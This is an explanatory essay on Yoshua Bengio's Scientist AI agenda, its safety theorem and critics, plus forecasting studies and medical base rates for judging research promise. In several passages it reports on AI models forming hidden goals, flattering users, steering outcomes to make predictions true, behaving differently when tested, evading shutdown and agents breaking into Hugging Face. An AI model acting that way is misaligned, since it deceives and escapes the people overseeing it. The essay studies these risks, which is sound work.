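In a January 2026 interview, Yoshua Bengio told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" about AI and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". But over the past year his optimism had risen "by a big margin", and he was now "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He credited his work at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. He gave 80,000 Hours a more specific reason in April 2026, saying that about eight months of mathematics had turned an intuition into precise conditions under which an AI system would be very unlikely to do harm of its own accord.

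It was his second big change of mind. Until late 2022 he played down the dangers of AI, although he had known the arguments for more than a decade. He now thinks he wanted to feel good about his work, and that it was easy to assume dangerous AI was a long way off. The release of ChatGPT convinced him that it was much closer. In 2023 he put the probability of doom at 20%, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

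### How Scientist AI would work

Companies train today's chatbots in two stages. A model first learns to imitate human writing by predicting the next word. Developers then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to reward it for finishing tasks and giving answers that people like. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. Human writing is full of people trying to survive and get their way, so a model that imitates it may behave as if it wanted to survive too. Rewards for pleasing people can teach it to flatter them.

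Scientist AI separates understanding the world from acting in it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world, and the design aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement from a user and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor returns 5%. An ordinary language model also calculates probabilities, but for which words are likely to come next.

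Before training, LawZero would sort the data into two formats. It would enter nearly all ordinary text as something that somebody said, with a record of who said it, when and where. It would enter only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results as facts. If a thousand people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns only that they wrote it. It has to find a good explanation for why they did, and it must assign some probability to the Earth really being flat. Everything else in the data about the planet counts against that, so a shared false belief is the better explanation.

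The two formats matter when people later ask the system questions. If a question is in the factual format, the predictor should give its own estimate of what is true, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives the answer a person might give. Verified facts about politics or psychology are scarce, but Bengio doesn't think the system needs many. It can learn the factual format from mathematics and code, and then has to apply it to everything else.

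Training pushes the predictor towards what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. Computing it would mean applying the used-car buyer's method on an enormous scale, starting with a prior that favours simple explanations of the world, updating it on the entire dataset, and reading off a probability for any statement. No computer can do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor honest if it aims at this posterior and nothing else, though an honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

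Accuracy alone wouldn't make a predictor safe, because one way to predict the world accurately is to change it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. An AI rewarded for correct forecasts might learn to do something similar. As an extreme case, Bengio notes that the world would be easier to predict if everyone were dead. Scientist AI learns only from a fixed set of past data, and its developers must not reward or select versions of it based on what happens after people act on its answers, even if a forecast comes true. LawZero calls this rule consequence-invariance. The AI can still predict consequences if somebody asks about them.

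Bengio and colleagues define the rule mathematically by swapping futures that nothing in the past distinguishes. Training should treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of their examples, forecasts nudge a number up or down a line. A predictor with the right symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from wherever it starts, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. It could still steer towards zero, which doesn't move when the line is reversed. So the symmetry excludes many hidden goals, but not all.

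The predictor's first practical use would be as a guardrail, a check that blocks dangerous outputs. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. The software around it then uses the predictor to estimate how likely harm is if the user sees this answer, compared with the user seeing nothing. If the estimate is 30%, the software withholds the answer. The same check could run on another company's AI agent, estimating the harm from each action before the agent takes it. People have to set the threshold for blocking, since it depends on how much risk they will accept.

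Bengio eventually wants an agent too, because companies want AI that does things. The software could use the predictor to find the action most likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then take it. But a clever agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly passes. Bengio thinks the guardrail has no chance against an agent trained separately to beat it, because no neural network is perfect. He plans to use one network for both the agent and the guardrail, train them together, and steer the agent away from actions whose risk the guardrail can't estimate reliably.

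### What the guarantee covers

LawZero released the theory paper on 2 July 2026. In its main theorem, a predictor counts as dangerous if it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an agreed limit, even with its guardrail on. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. C is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were instead a trillion, the limit on that chance would be 100% and therefore useless.

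The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is hard, and Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can calculate either directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users, sending 100 risky messages to each. To let this happen, the guardrail must wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

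Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. It is so small because it assumes the mistakes are independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. If a single flaw, such as underrating the harm of gradual persuasion, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be 1 in 100. They reply that a broad flaw would usually hurt a predictor's training score and put it in a different group, while few narrow flaws would happen to support the same harmful plan. This only partly answers the objection, because R is the worst share in any group. They acknowledge they haven't formally established a small R for any specific scenario.

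They argue that C is small because training contains no information about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This depends on developers having followed the rule of consequence-invariance, which is hard to confirm from a finished system's behaviour. The paper's simpler fallback result needs no assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe on the further assumption that the posterior itself would be. Thousands of answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could together make the total risk unacceptable.

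Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only harm from hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on a predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". Bengio had gone further in April, when he said that the same kind of mathematics could protect an agent. The July paper leaves agents, the product that companies most want, for future work.

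The guarantee also requires training a model from scratch. Continuing to train an existing model with the new method would be much cheaper, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers would then lose the guarantee. He thought the result would "probably" still be fine. He also put the level of safety he was proposing at about 99.999%, but he meant only safety from deceptive behaviour. Using that figure requires first estimating how likely a real system is to meet the theorem's conditions.

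### What remains untested

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI was "mostly theoretical" and described two experiments he wanted to run. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would retrain a larger existing model and measure whether deception kept falling as retraining continued. Both experiments also had to show that the models didn't become less capable, which was proving hard to measure. LawZero had found that most openly available models scored lower after a little retraining on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the standard tests.

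Nobody knew how well a predictor that had learned the factual format from mathematics and code would judge claims about people. Wiblin could imagine it working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expected that if the predictor failed, it would err on the side of caution and give probabilities far from 0% and 100%. That would make a guardrail safer, but the guardrail might also block so much that nobody would use it.

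The theory has since been published, but the experiments seem to be some way behind. In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues set out what the data-sorting step must achieve but don't give a finished method for it, and they list testing their assumptions about language as future work. They also suggest testing whether R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. This search would refute the claim if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In under a year the agenda has gone from a largely unpublished idea to a published theorem, but it still needs small trials, full-scale trials and adoption.

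### What critics say

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an AI agent, and that Bengio's method would fall short for both practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. This last objection seems less of a problem for the 2026 version, which doesn't need the predictor to be ignorant of itself. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, and rely on the training rule to keep it from having any stake in those effects.

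A stronger worry about hidden goals remains, which is that a large network might contain beliefs that never appear in its written output, and an internal process that uses them to steer its answers. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. They argue that such a steering process would either show up in the predictor's written explanations or need a coordinated pattern of errors. The answer therefore still depends on whether R and C are small.

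*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* accepts that the proposal may work for a predictor on its own, but examines what happens when people add software that turns it into an agent. Preventing people from adding such software, or ensuring that it is safe, is a matter of governance that no theorem about the predictor can settle. Bengio largely agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.

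Other critics, unnamed in 80,000 Hours' summary of the episode, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), think that Scientist AI may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter, given how fast and expensive the leading models have become. Bengio's answer is to release a rough guardrail early. It wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions, but it could be useful on top of existing agents while his team works on the version with stronger guarantees, which he thinks might take "more years than months".

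Whether companies would adopt Scientist AI depends heavily on how capable it is. Dung and Mai, in the comparison of alignment methods described earlier, expected it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models. Bengio expects it to be more capable, because it has to reason in explicit steps and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in a method that gave them better products. Bengio replied that they hadn't seen his mathematics and were too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different approach. Part of that explanation no longer holds after the July paper, but it will remain unclear who is right until someone builds a working model.

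### What changed in Bengio's outlook

Bengio became more confident that a technical solution exists, but he was more tentative about timing. He told Goldman he was "more and more confident" that the work would take "a reasonable number of years" and so "might" make a difference before misaligned AI became too powerful. He didn't say that humanity would probably avoid catastrophe.

Bengio also changed his ranking of the dangers. He told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize lasting power was now probably more likely than loss of control, because he could see a way to avoid losing control. Such a group could use AI for surveillance, propaganda and weapons, and might be harder to remove than any past dictatorship. Scientist AI wouldn't prevent this. Bengio wants an international coalition to share control of advanced AI, and LawZero has appointed a board partly to keep its own work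 from becoming what he called "a tool of domination".

He has sounded no less alarmed since. On 11 September 2026 he wrote that the misbehaviour of AI agents could keep getting more severe unless developers changed how they train the most advanced models. A few days later, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he warned that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". The interview followed OpenAI's disclosure that a swarm of AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In November, CBS News quoted a similar warning from him in the headline of *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

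In his October letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) told employees of the leading AI companies that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. He also wrote that he didn't expect enough government regulation in time and that none of the companies was prepared to build AI safely. These views are consistent because he thinks a safe method exists but the companies building the most powerful systems aren't using it. A reader who took only the hopeful sentence from the letter would lower their estimate of catastrophic risk by more than Bengio's position supports.

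### Funding work that may fail

Bengio thinks Scientist AI would be worth funding even if it were unlikely to succeed. He considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable, and told 80,000 Hours that refusing to try would be irrational, although nobody can promise success. He also thinks it foolish to rely on one approach when nobody knows what will work. He compares the usual approach, in which companies find bad behaviour in their models and train it away, to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing.

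Wiblin explained why many safety researchers still choose that approach. They may believe that reckless companies are exposing humanity to a 50% risk of disaster, and that fixing the worst mistakes could cut it to 10%, a reduction of 40 percentage points. A much better method that then cut the risk from 10% to zero would reduce it by only 10 more. Bengio answered that getting to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale. But as Wiblin pointed out, expected value is what matters when the aim is to make disaster less likely, and by that measure his arithmetic is right.

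However, the comparison assumes that the ordinary fixes work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they cut the risk from 50% to 10% and a 40% chance that they achieve nothing. The expected risk is then 60% × 10% + 40% × 50%, or 26%. A method that removed all of it would lower the risk by 26 percentage points, not 10, because it would also help if the fixes failed. Even with a 5% chance of success, it would lower the expected risk by 1.3 points, enough to justify a large budget.

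LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, and in September Canada and Germany together awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars (about $216 million). Bengio thought in April that a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions and that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. The new money makes a proof of concept more likely, but it is still unclear who would pay for the full-scale model.

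### Hinton's proposal and Leike's evidence

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, offered a different reason for hope in August 2025. At a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would care about people even after it became more intelligent than they are. His model was a mother and her baby, a rare case in which a less intelligent being strongly influences a more intelligent one. He didn't have a method for doing this, and no theorem or trial supported the proposal, so it was an idea in the terms used earlier.

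Hinton's proposal is also nearly the opposite of Bengio's. Hinton wants AI to have and keep the goal of human welfare, while Bengio wants a core system with no goals at all. LawZero writes that its training produces neither a flatterer nor a schemer but "does not thereby produce a saint", and it regards the predictor's indifference as an advantage. Someone who finds one proposal convincing can't simply count the other as further support, because the two rest on different views of what makes AI safe.

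In December 2024, eight months before the conference, Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. That estimate therefore does not measure the effect of this idea. News reports repeated it alongside his proposal, which could give the impression that he had taken maternal instincts into account. He has also continued to ask for precautions. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reported that Hinton, Bengio and more than 400 colleagues want AI models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default.

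Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, became more hopeful because of a different kind of evidence, results from existing models. He argued in early 2026 that alignment was not yet solved but looked increasingly solvable. Companies already use such models, but methods that work on them may fail on much more capable ones. Bengio intends his theory to hold however capable the system becomes, but nobody has yet shown that a real system can satisfy its conditions.

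Bengio doubts the kind of evidence that Leike uses. He told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently. He also suspected AI companies of groupthink. Wiblin was less pessimistic. He guessed that the ordinary approach was more likely than not to prevent catastrophic misalignment, but he thought odds only somewhat better than even were far too low.

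Evidence from existing models can also become less encouraging. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, months after Leike made his argument, and involved another company's agents. Anyone who grew more hopeful because models had been behaving well should have become somewhat less hopeful on hearing about it. Bengio's theorem gave no prediction about those agents, so the incident neither supports nor undermines it. Most news therefore has little bearing on his optimism until LawZero publishes its own results.

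### Learning from someone else's change of mind

We can't tell how far Bengio's estimate of the risk fell. When Wiblin asked whether it had gone up or down since 2023, Bengio preferred "to stay out of the p(doom) game", because scientists have no data from which to calculate such a number. He said only that the risk was far too high. "By a big margin" could therefore mean a fall from 20% to 5%, or a much smaller fall combined with a new sense that the problem has a solution. Leike argued about whether alignment can be solved and did not say how much the probability of catastrophe had changed. Of the three, only Hinton has given a recent figure, and it predates his proposal.

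The cause of Bengio's change in outlook is also uncertain, even though he names one. During the same period he founded an organisation, hired a team and raised millions of dollars. He told Wiblin that deciding to act saved him from his anxiety about AI, so he would probably have felt better even if the mathematics had gone less well. He admits that wanting to feel good about his work biases him, as it biases everyone. But he has given up a comfortable belief about his own research before, when he concluded that it was helping to create a danger.

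Bengio announced his optimism in January 2026 and published the theorem in July, so for six months outsiders could do little more than decide how far to trust him. Now they can examine his reasons. A mathematician who finds the argument for a small R convincing has grounds for hope that don't depend on Bengio's reputation, and one who finds a gap can give his confidence less weight. Giving full weight to both the argument and his confidence in it would count much of the same evidence twice.

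The publicly known cases are a biased sample, because journalists write about famous researchers who find hope and seldom about those who spend two years on an idea and end up as worried as before. The hopeful announcements also can't be used to estimate a likelihood ratio until the agendas behind them have succeeded or failed. Neither Scientist AI nor maternal instincts has so far succeeded or failed, and nobody knows yet whether the methods behind Leike's hope will work on much more capable systems.

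## What forecasters say would change their estimates

Researchers who announce that they are more hopeful seldom tell the public how far their risk estimates fell. In two small studies, with answers collected in 2023 and early 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people in advance what their estimates would become if a particular event happened. These studies are the most direct measurements of how much success in alignment research would change the estimates of people who have thought hard about AI risk.

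### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about the risk. Eleven were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers whom the study's funder had recommended. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

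The sceptics and the concerned participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, but their estimates had hardly changed. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

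Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited how politicians and the public responded to AI after GPT-4's release. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought a non-catastrophic AI takeover was more likely, and one gave no reason. Nobody mentioned a new alignment idea. These were actual changes of mind, whereas the study's other results are answers to hypothetical questions.

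Rosenberg and colleagues asked the hypothetical questions to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. Participants estimated the chance that each event would happen by 2030, and the risk if it did. They spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few. The table gives the medians for some of the events. The groups' initial risk estimates were 25% and 0.10%.

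| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| A capable language model reliably never describes violence | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.10% |
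| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.00% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.30% |

### What a solution would be worth

The concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if experts it chose judged that there was a solution that "most people who thought about this carefully agree should work". The odds against catastrophe would rise from 3:1 to 49:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 16 in favour of safety, compared with 6 for the demanding trial imagined earlier. The solution would count even if nobody had tested it on a real system. LawZero's theorem, which rests on unconfirmed assumptions, is a long way from that level of agreement.

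A remaining risk of 2% allows only a small chance of catastrophe because a solution arrives too late or companies ignore it. The estimate may be this low partly because of how participants read the question. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of them imagined what else would probably be true if the event had happened, instead of changing only that one fact. If experts agree on a solution by 2030, alignment has probably turned out to be easier than feared, and companies may well be taking it seriously. The 23-point fall therefore reflects these other differences as well as the effect of the solution itself.

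The language model that never describes violence would still cut the estimate to 8%, though it sounds like a much smaller achievement. The question required that the model withstand deliberate attempts to break it, and that there be solid theoretical reasons to expect it always would. Several concerned participants said the theoretical part was what impressed them, since it would mean that researchers understood how such models work.

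The sceptics also gave an agreed solution a 5% chance, but it wouldn't have changed their median estimate. So the two groups disagreed about how much it mattered whether alignment researchers succeeded by 2030, not about how likely they were to succeed. Some sceptics already expected people to solve the problem when they needed to, and many thought that killing everyone would be very hard even for a hostile AI. The sceptics also expected the danger later, with a median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

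Demonstrated harm would move the sceptics far more. Their median would rise tenfold if testers found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, and thirteenfold if AI killed people in two escalating incidents. Their answers imply that they should pay more attention to events like the break-in at Hugging Face than to a theorem about safe predictors. Answering the question about self-copying AI would narrow the gap between the groups more than answering any other, but only by about 5% for a typical pair. Most of this expected narrowing comes from the concerned group lowering its estimates slightly if testers found no such abilities.

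Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study debated the concerned group's greater trust in theory. One suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because they have no past cases to point to. Another accepted this but answered that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with good track records is a bad sign. The objection to long arguments also applies to theoretical arguments for safety, so someone who discounts a many-step argument that AI will kill everyone should also discount a many-step argument that a new design won't.

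### When respected researchers become more hopeful

The question closest to the problem that Bengio's announcement raises was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. If they did, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, a steeper drop than the researchers would need to report.

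That comparison exaggerates the group's deference, because the two medians can come from different people. A participant given the alias Riley had the median answer to this question in terms of informativeness. If the researchers halved their estimates, Riley would also halve theirs, from 30% to 15%. Riley thought there was a 20% chance of the researchers doing so, which by conservation of expected evidence means that Riley's estimate would rise to 33.8% if they didn't. On average, this question would widen the gap between the groups more than any other, because the researchers will probably not change their minds and people like Riley would then be more worried.

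Each group gave the most weight to changes of mind among people like its own members. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction risk at 5% or more by 2030. A yes would raise the sceptics' own median from 0.10% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason for this pattern is that people expect a trusted group to change its mind only if surprising information has come to light. Bengio's announcement is weaker evidence than such a shift among superforecasters would be, because he is one person and has given no new figure.

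### Measuring how informative a question is

Both studies rank questions by value of information. The used-car example measured this by how far an estimate was likely to move in percentage points. The Institute uses a logarithmic measure instead, partly because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% may matter more than one from 15% to 18%. If an estimate moves from p to q, the information gained is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

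For Riley, a fall from 30% to 15% scores 0.061 and a rise to 33.8% scores 0.0033. Weighted by their chances, these give 20% × 0.061 + 80% × 0.0033, or 0.0148. The most informative question possible would be whether the catastrophe will happen. Learning the answer to that would remove all of Riley's uncertainty, which is

−0.3 × ln 0.3 − 0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.611.

The question about the researchers therefore scores 0.0148 / 0.611, or 2.4% of the maximum, which means Riley expects the answer to remove 2.4% of the uncertainty about catastrophe. A question can get a low score even if one of its answers would halve someone's risk estimate. The question about an agreed solution to alignment by 2030 scores even lower with the concerned group, at a median of 1.5%, because they think one is very unlikely by then.

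### If aligned AI is built

The second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the best early signs of danger from AI and turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters and eleven concerned experts then rated a selection of these, along with some popular questions from forecasting websites. The main survey took place in July 2023. The outcome this time was AI reducing the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The experts put the risk at 17% on average and the superforecasters at 0.25%.

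One popular question was whether OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, the goal of its Superalignment team. Seven superforecasters rated this question, labeled "superalignment success", and it scored 0.28% of the maximum. Their highest-scoring question, about AI killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%.

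We can't tell from the score of 0.28% whether the superforecasters thought success unlikely or unimportant. Someone who put the risk at 0.25% and OpenAI's chance of success at 10% would get this score if success would cut their risk estimate to about 0.12%. They might think success would be very good news but not expect it.

The experts did not rate the OpenAI question, but six of them rated a related one, whether the world would still have no aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2070. That question had the highest average score of any the experts rated, at 14.71% of the maximum. On average, they gave a 46% chance of this outcome and said it would multiply their risk estimate by 1.5.

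Those two averages imply an answer for the hopeful case. The later estimates must average back to the starting one, so if r is the multiplier when aligned AGI does exist,

46% × 1.5 + 54% × r = 1.

This gives r = 0.31 / 0.54, or about 0.57. An expert's initial estimate of 17% would fall to roughly 10% if aligned AGI existed by 2070, and rise to about 25% if it didn't.

This calculation is rough because it treats the group as a single person. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of no aligned AGI and a multiplier of 1.2, while another gives 12% and 1.8. Their averages are again 46% and 1.5, but if aligned AGI appeared, the first expert's risk would fall by four-fifths and the second's by only about a tenth. The averages also don't explain the reported score of 14.71% of the maximum. A single person who moved from 17% to either 10% or 25% would score about 5%, so at least some of the six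 must expect a much larger change.

To meet the question's standard for success, the system must do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and on the best available alignment tests. The median leading safety researcher must also be at least 75% confident that the system is truly aligned and not merely pretending, and fewer than one in ten can be below 50%. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote the question, the programming requirement was far beyond existing models. AI has since advanced so much that alignment is now the demanding part.

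However, a world without aligned AGI might be safer because it might have no AGI at all. The superforecasters seem to have had this in mind, since the absence of aligned AGI would multiply their risk estimate by 0.8. Its existence would therefore raise their estimate slightly. If some of the experts reasoned similarly, the fall in the experts' estimate from 17% to 10% understates how much they would expect alignment to reduce the risk in a world that certainly had AGI.

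A working aligned system would leave these experts at about 10%, while an agreed theory would leave the concerned group in the first study at 2%. This difference is odd, especially as many of the same people may have answered both. Timing could explain some of it, because a theory agreed by 2030 might arrive before the most dangerous systems, while an aligned AGI in 2065 might arrive after them. One aligned system also would not stop another company from building a misaligned one. So few people answered that some of the difference may be noise.

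### From success to a proposal

All of these figures describe success, so the same people should move much less on hearing of a proposal. How much less depends on how far the proposal raises the chance of success. Take someone with the concerned group's median answers: a 25% risk, a 5% chance of an agreed solution by 2030, and a 2% risk if one appears. For the numbers to average out, their risk without a solution must be about 26.2%. If a new agenda persuades them that the chance of a solution is 10% instead of 5%, their estimate becomes

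10% × 2% + 90% × 26.2% = 23.8%.

Doubling the chance of a solution from 5% to 10% thus lowers the risk by 1.2 points. To lower it by 10 points, the agenda would have to raise that chance to about 46%, which is a large increase to expect from untested work. The conditional trees figures similarly imply that raising the chance of aligned AGI by 2070 from 54% to 59% would lower the average expert's risk estimate by about 0.8 points.

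These calculations assume the proposal matters only by making that particular success more likely. Progress after 2030 would add something to the first figure. But the people in these examples are those who care most about alignment research, and a typical sceptic's estimate wouldn't change at all.

The experts also expected to learn much more from later events than from earlier ones. Questions with answers due between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. This was one of the study's few statistically significant differences (p = 0.043). News from the next few years, including most news about untested agendas, would resolve almost none of their uncertainty.

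### Hypothetical and real changes of mind

Only four to six experts answered each question in the conditional trees study, and the Forecasting Research Institute warned against reading too much into any one number. One person's answers could dominate an average. The superforecasters' top question for 2030, about AI shutting many people out of things like banking, voting or travel, averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, largely because of one respondent. That person thought the event had only a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gave the question a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven respondents' scores averaged about 0.5%.

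The same people also gave unstable answers. The superforecasters had rated most of the questions two months earlier, spending about a minute on each. For questions about 2030, the correlation between those quick scores and the later, more careful ones was practically zero (0.03), though only a minority of the questions had been reworded in between. In the first study, more thought may even have reversed an answer. After ten minutes on a question about escalating deadly incidents, the concerned group said such incidents would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After about an hour on a fuller version, they said 17%, which was below their starting estimate, mostly because they now expected such incidents to frighten governments into acting. They spent only ten minutes on the question about an agreed solution to alignment, so the fall to 2% could change as much with more thought.

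Forecasters' estimates can also change for reasons the listed questions don't cover. Between July 2023 and early 2024, one superforecaster raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, which raised the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. Only two of the fifteen hypothetical events in the main comparison would have raised the group's risk estimate by a larger factor on average. McCaslin and colleagues don't know whether the two forecasters were responding to events or had thought harder about the scenarios.

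Both studies also recruited people who were very worried and people who were hardly worried but left out those in between, so they can't show how someone near the AI researchers' median of 5% would respond to an alignment breakthrough. The Institute's more recent expert figures, from May and June 2026, compare slow with rapid AI progress, so they don't show how those experts would respond to a breakthrough either. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to their participants as the questions are settled, starting in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would.

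## How often promising medical research delivers

How much a proposal should lower a risk estimate depends largely on its chance of success. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies had little evidence to use when they guessed at that chance. Medical researchers have much better records. They have spent decades counting how many promising ideas became treatments, how long the successes took and at what stage the others were abandoned.

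### Papers that promised a treatment

An AI safety agenda that exists only as an argument or a theorem is most like a laboratory discovery that its discoverers say could lead to a treatment. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, checked how far 101 such discoveries had progressed by October 2002. The discoveries had been published about twenty years earlier, between 1979 and 1983, in six major basic-science journals, in articles that clearly claimed promise for treating or preventing disease.

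| Stage reached | Ideas | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed use in patients | 5 | 5% |
| Wide use for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison group, so any difference in results probably comes from the treatment. Most of the ideas, 74, never reached such a trial, and only eight were tested without a favourable result. Even among the 19 ideas with a favourable trial, 14 were not in licensed use. Because the counts are small, a true licensing rate anywhere from about 2% to 11% could have produced the observed 5% by chance.

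Ideas that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later. Clinical testing came about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19) when one of a paper's authors worked in industry. Companies may have supplied the money and skill that trials require, or they may have joined projects that were already close to a product. Under either explanation, an AI safety agenda would be more likely to get an early trial if a company that builds advanced models took part.

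In the first worked example above, a new agenda had a 2% chance of working, being ready in time and being adopted. That is between the 5% of these ideas that reached licensed use and the 1% that reached wide use. The expected fall in risk, which was 0.32 percentage points at 2%, would be 0.8 points at 5% and 0.16 points at 1%.

The results change a little with a different choice of papers. *Animal to human translation*, a review of this kind of research, cites a study in which about a third of highly cited animal experiments led to randomised trials. However, papers often gain citations because later work goes well, so citation counts can't be used to judge a proposal published last month. The review also cites a study of 51 applications to experiment on animals, which found very little benefit to patients, but it covered only the next ten years, which may have been too short.

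### From animal experiments to approval

A therapy that has worked in animals has some evidence behind it, as an AI safety method does after a small trial. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) covers 367 therapies for 54 diseases, drawn from 122 earlier reviews. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval.

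That 5% depends heavily on the mix of diseases. Circulatory diseases, including stroke, account for 166 of the 281 therapies, and only 1% of those won approval. Roughly one in ten of the rest did. Three of the 15 cancer therapies (20%) won approval, but with so few cases that figure could easily have been half or twice as high. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that they drew on reviews about moving therapies from animals to people, and that researchers may write more of these reviews in fields that have already had some success. The true rates could therefore be lower.

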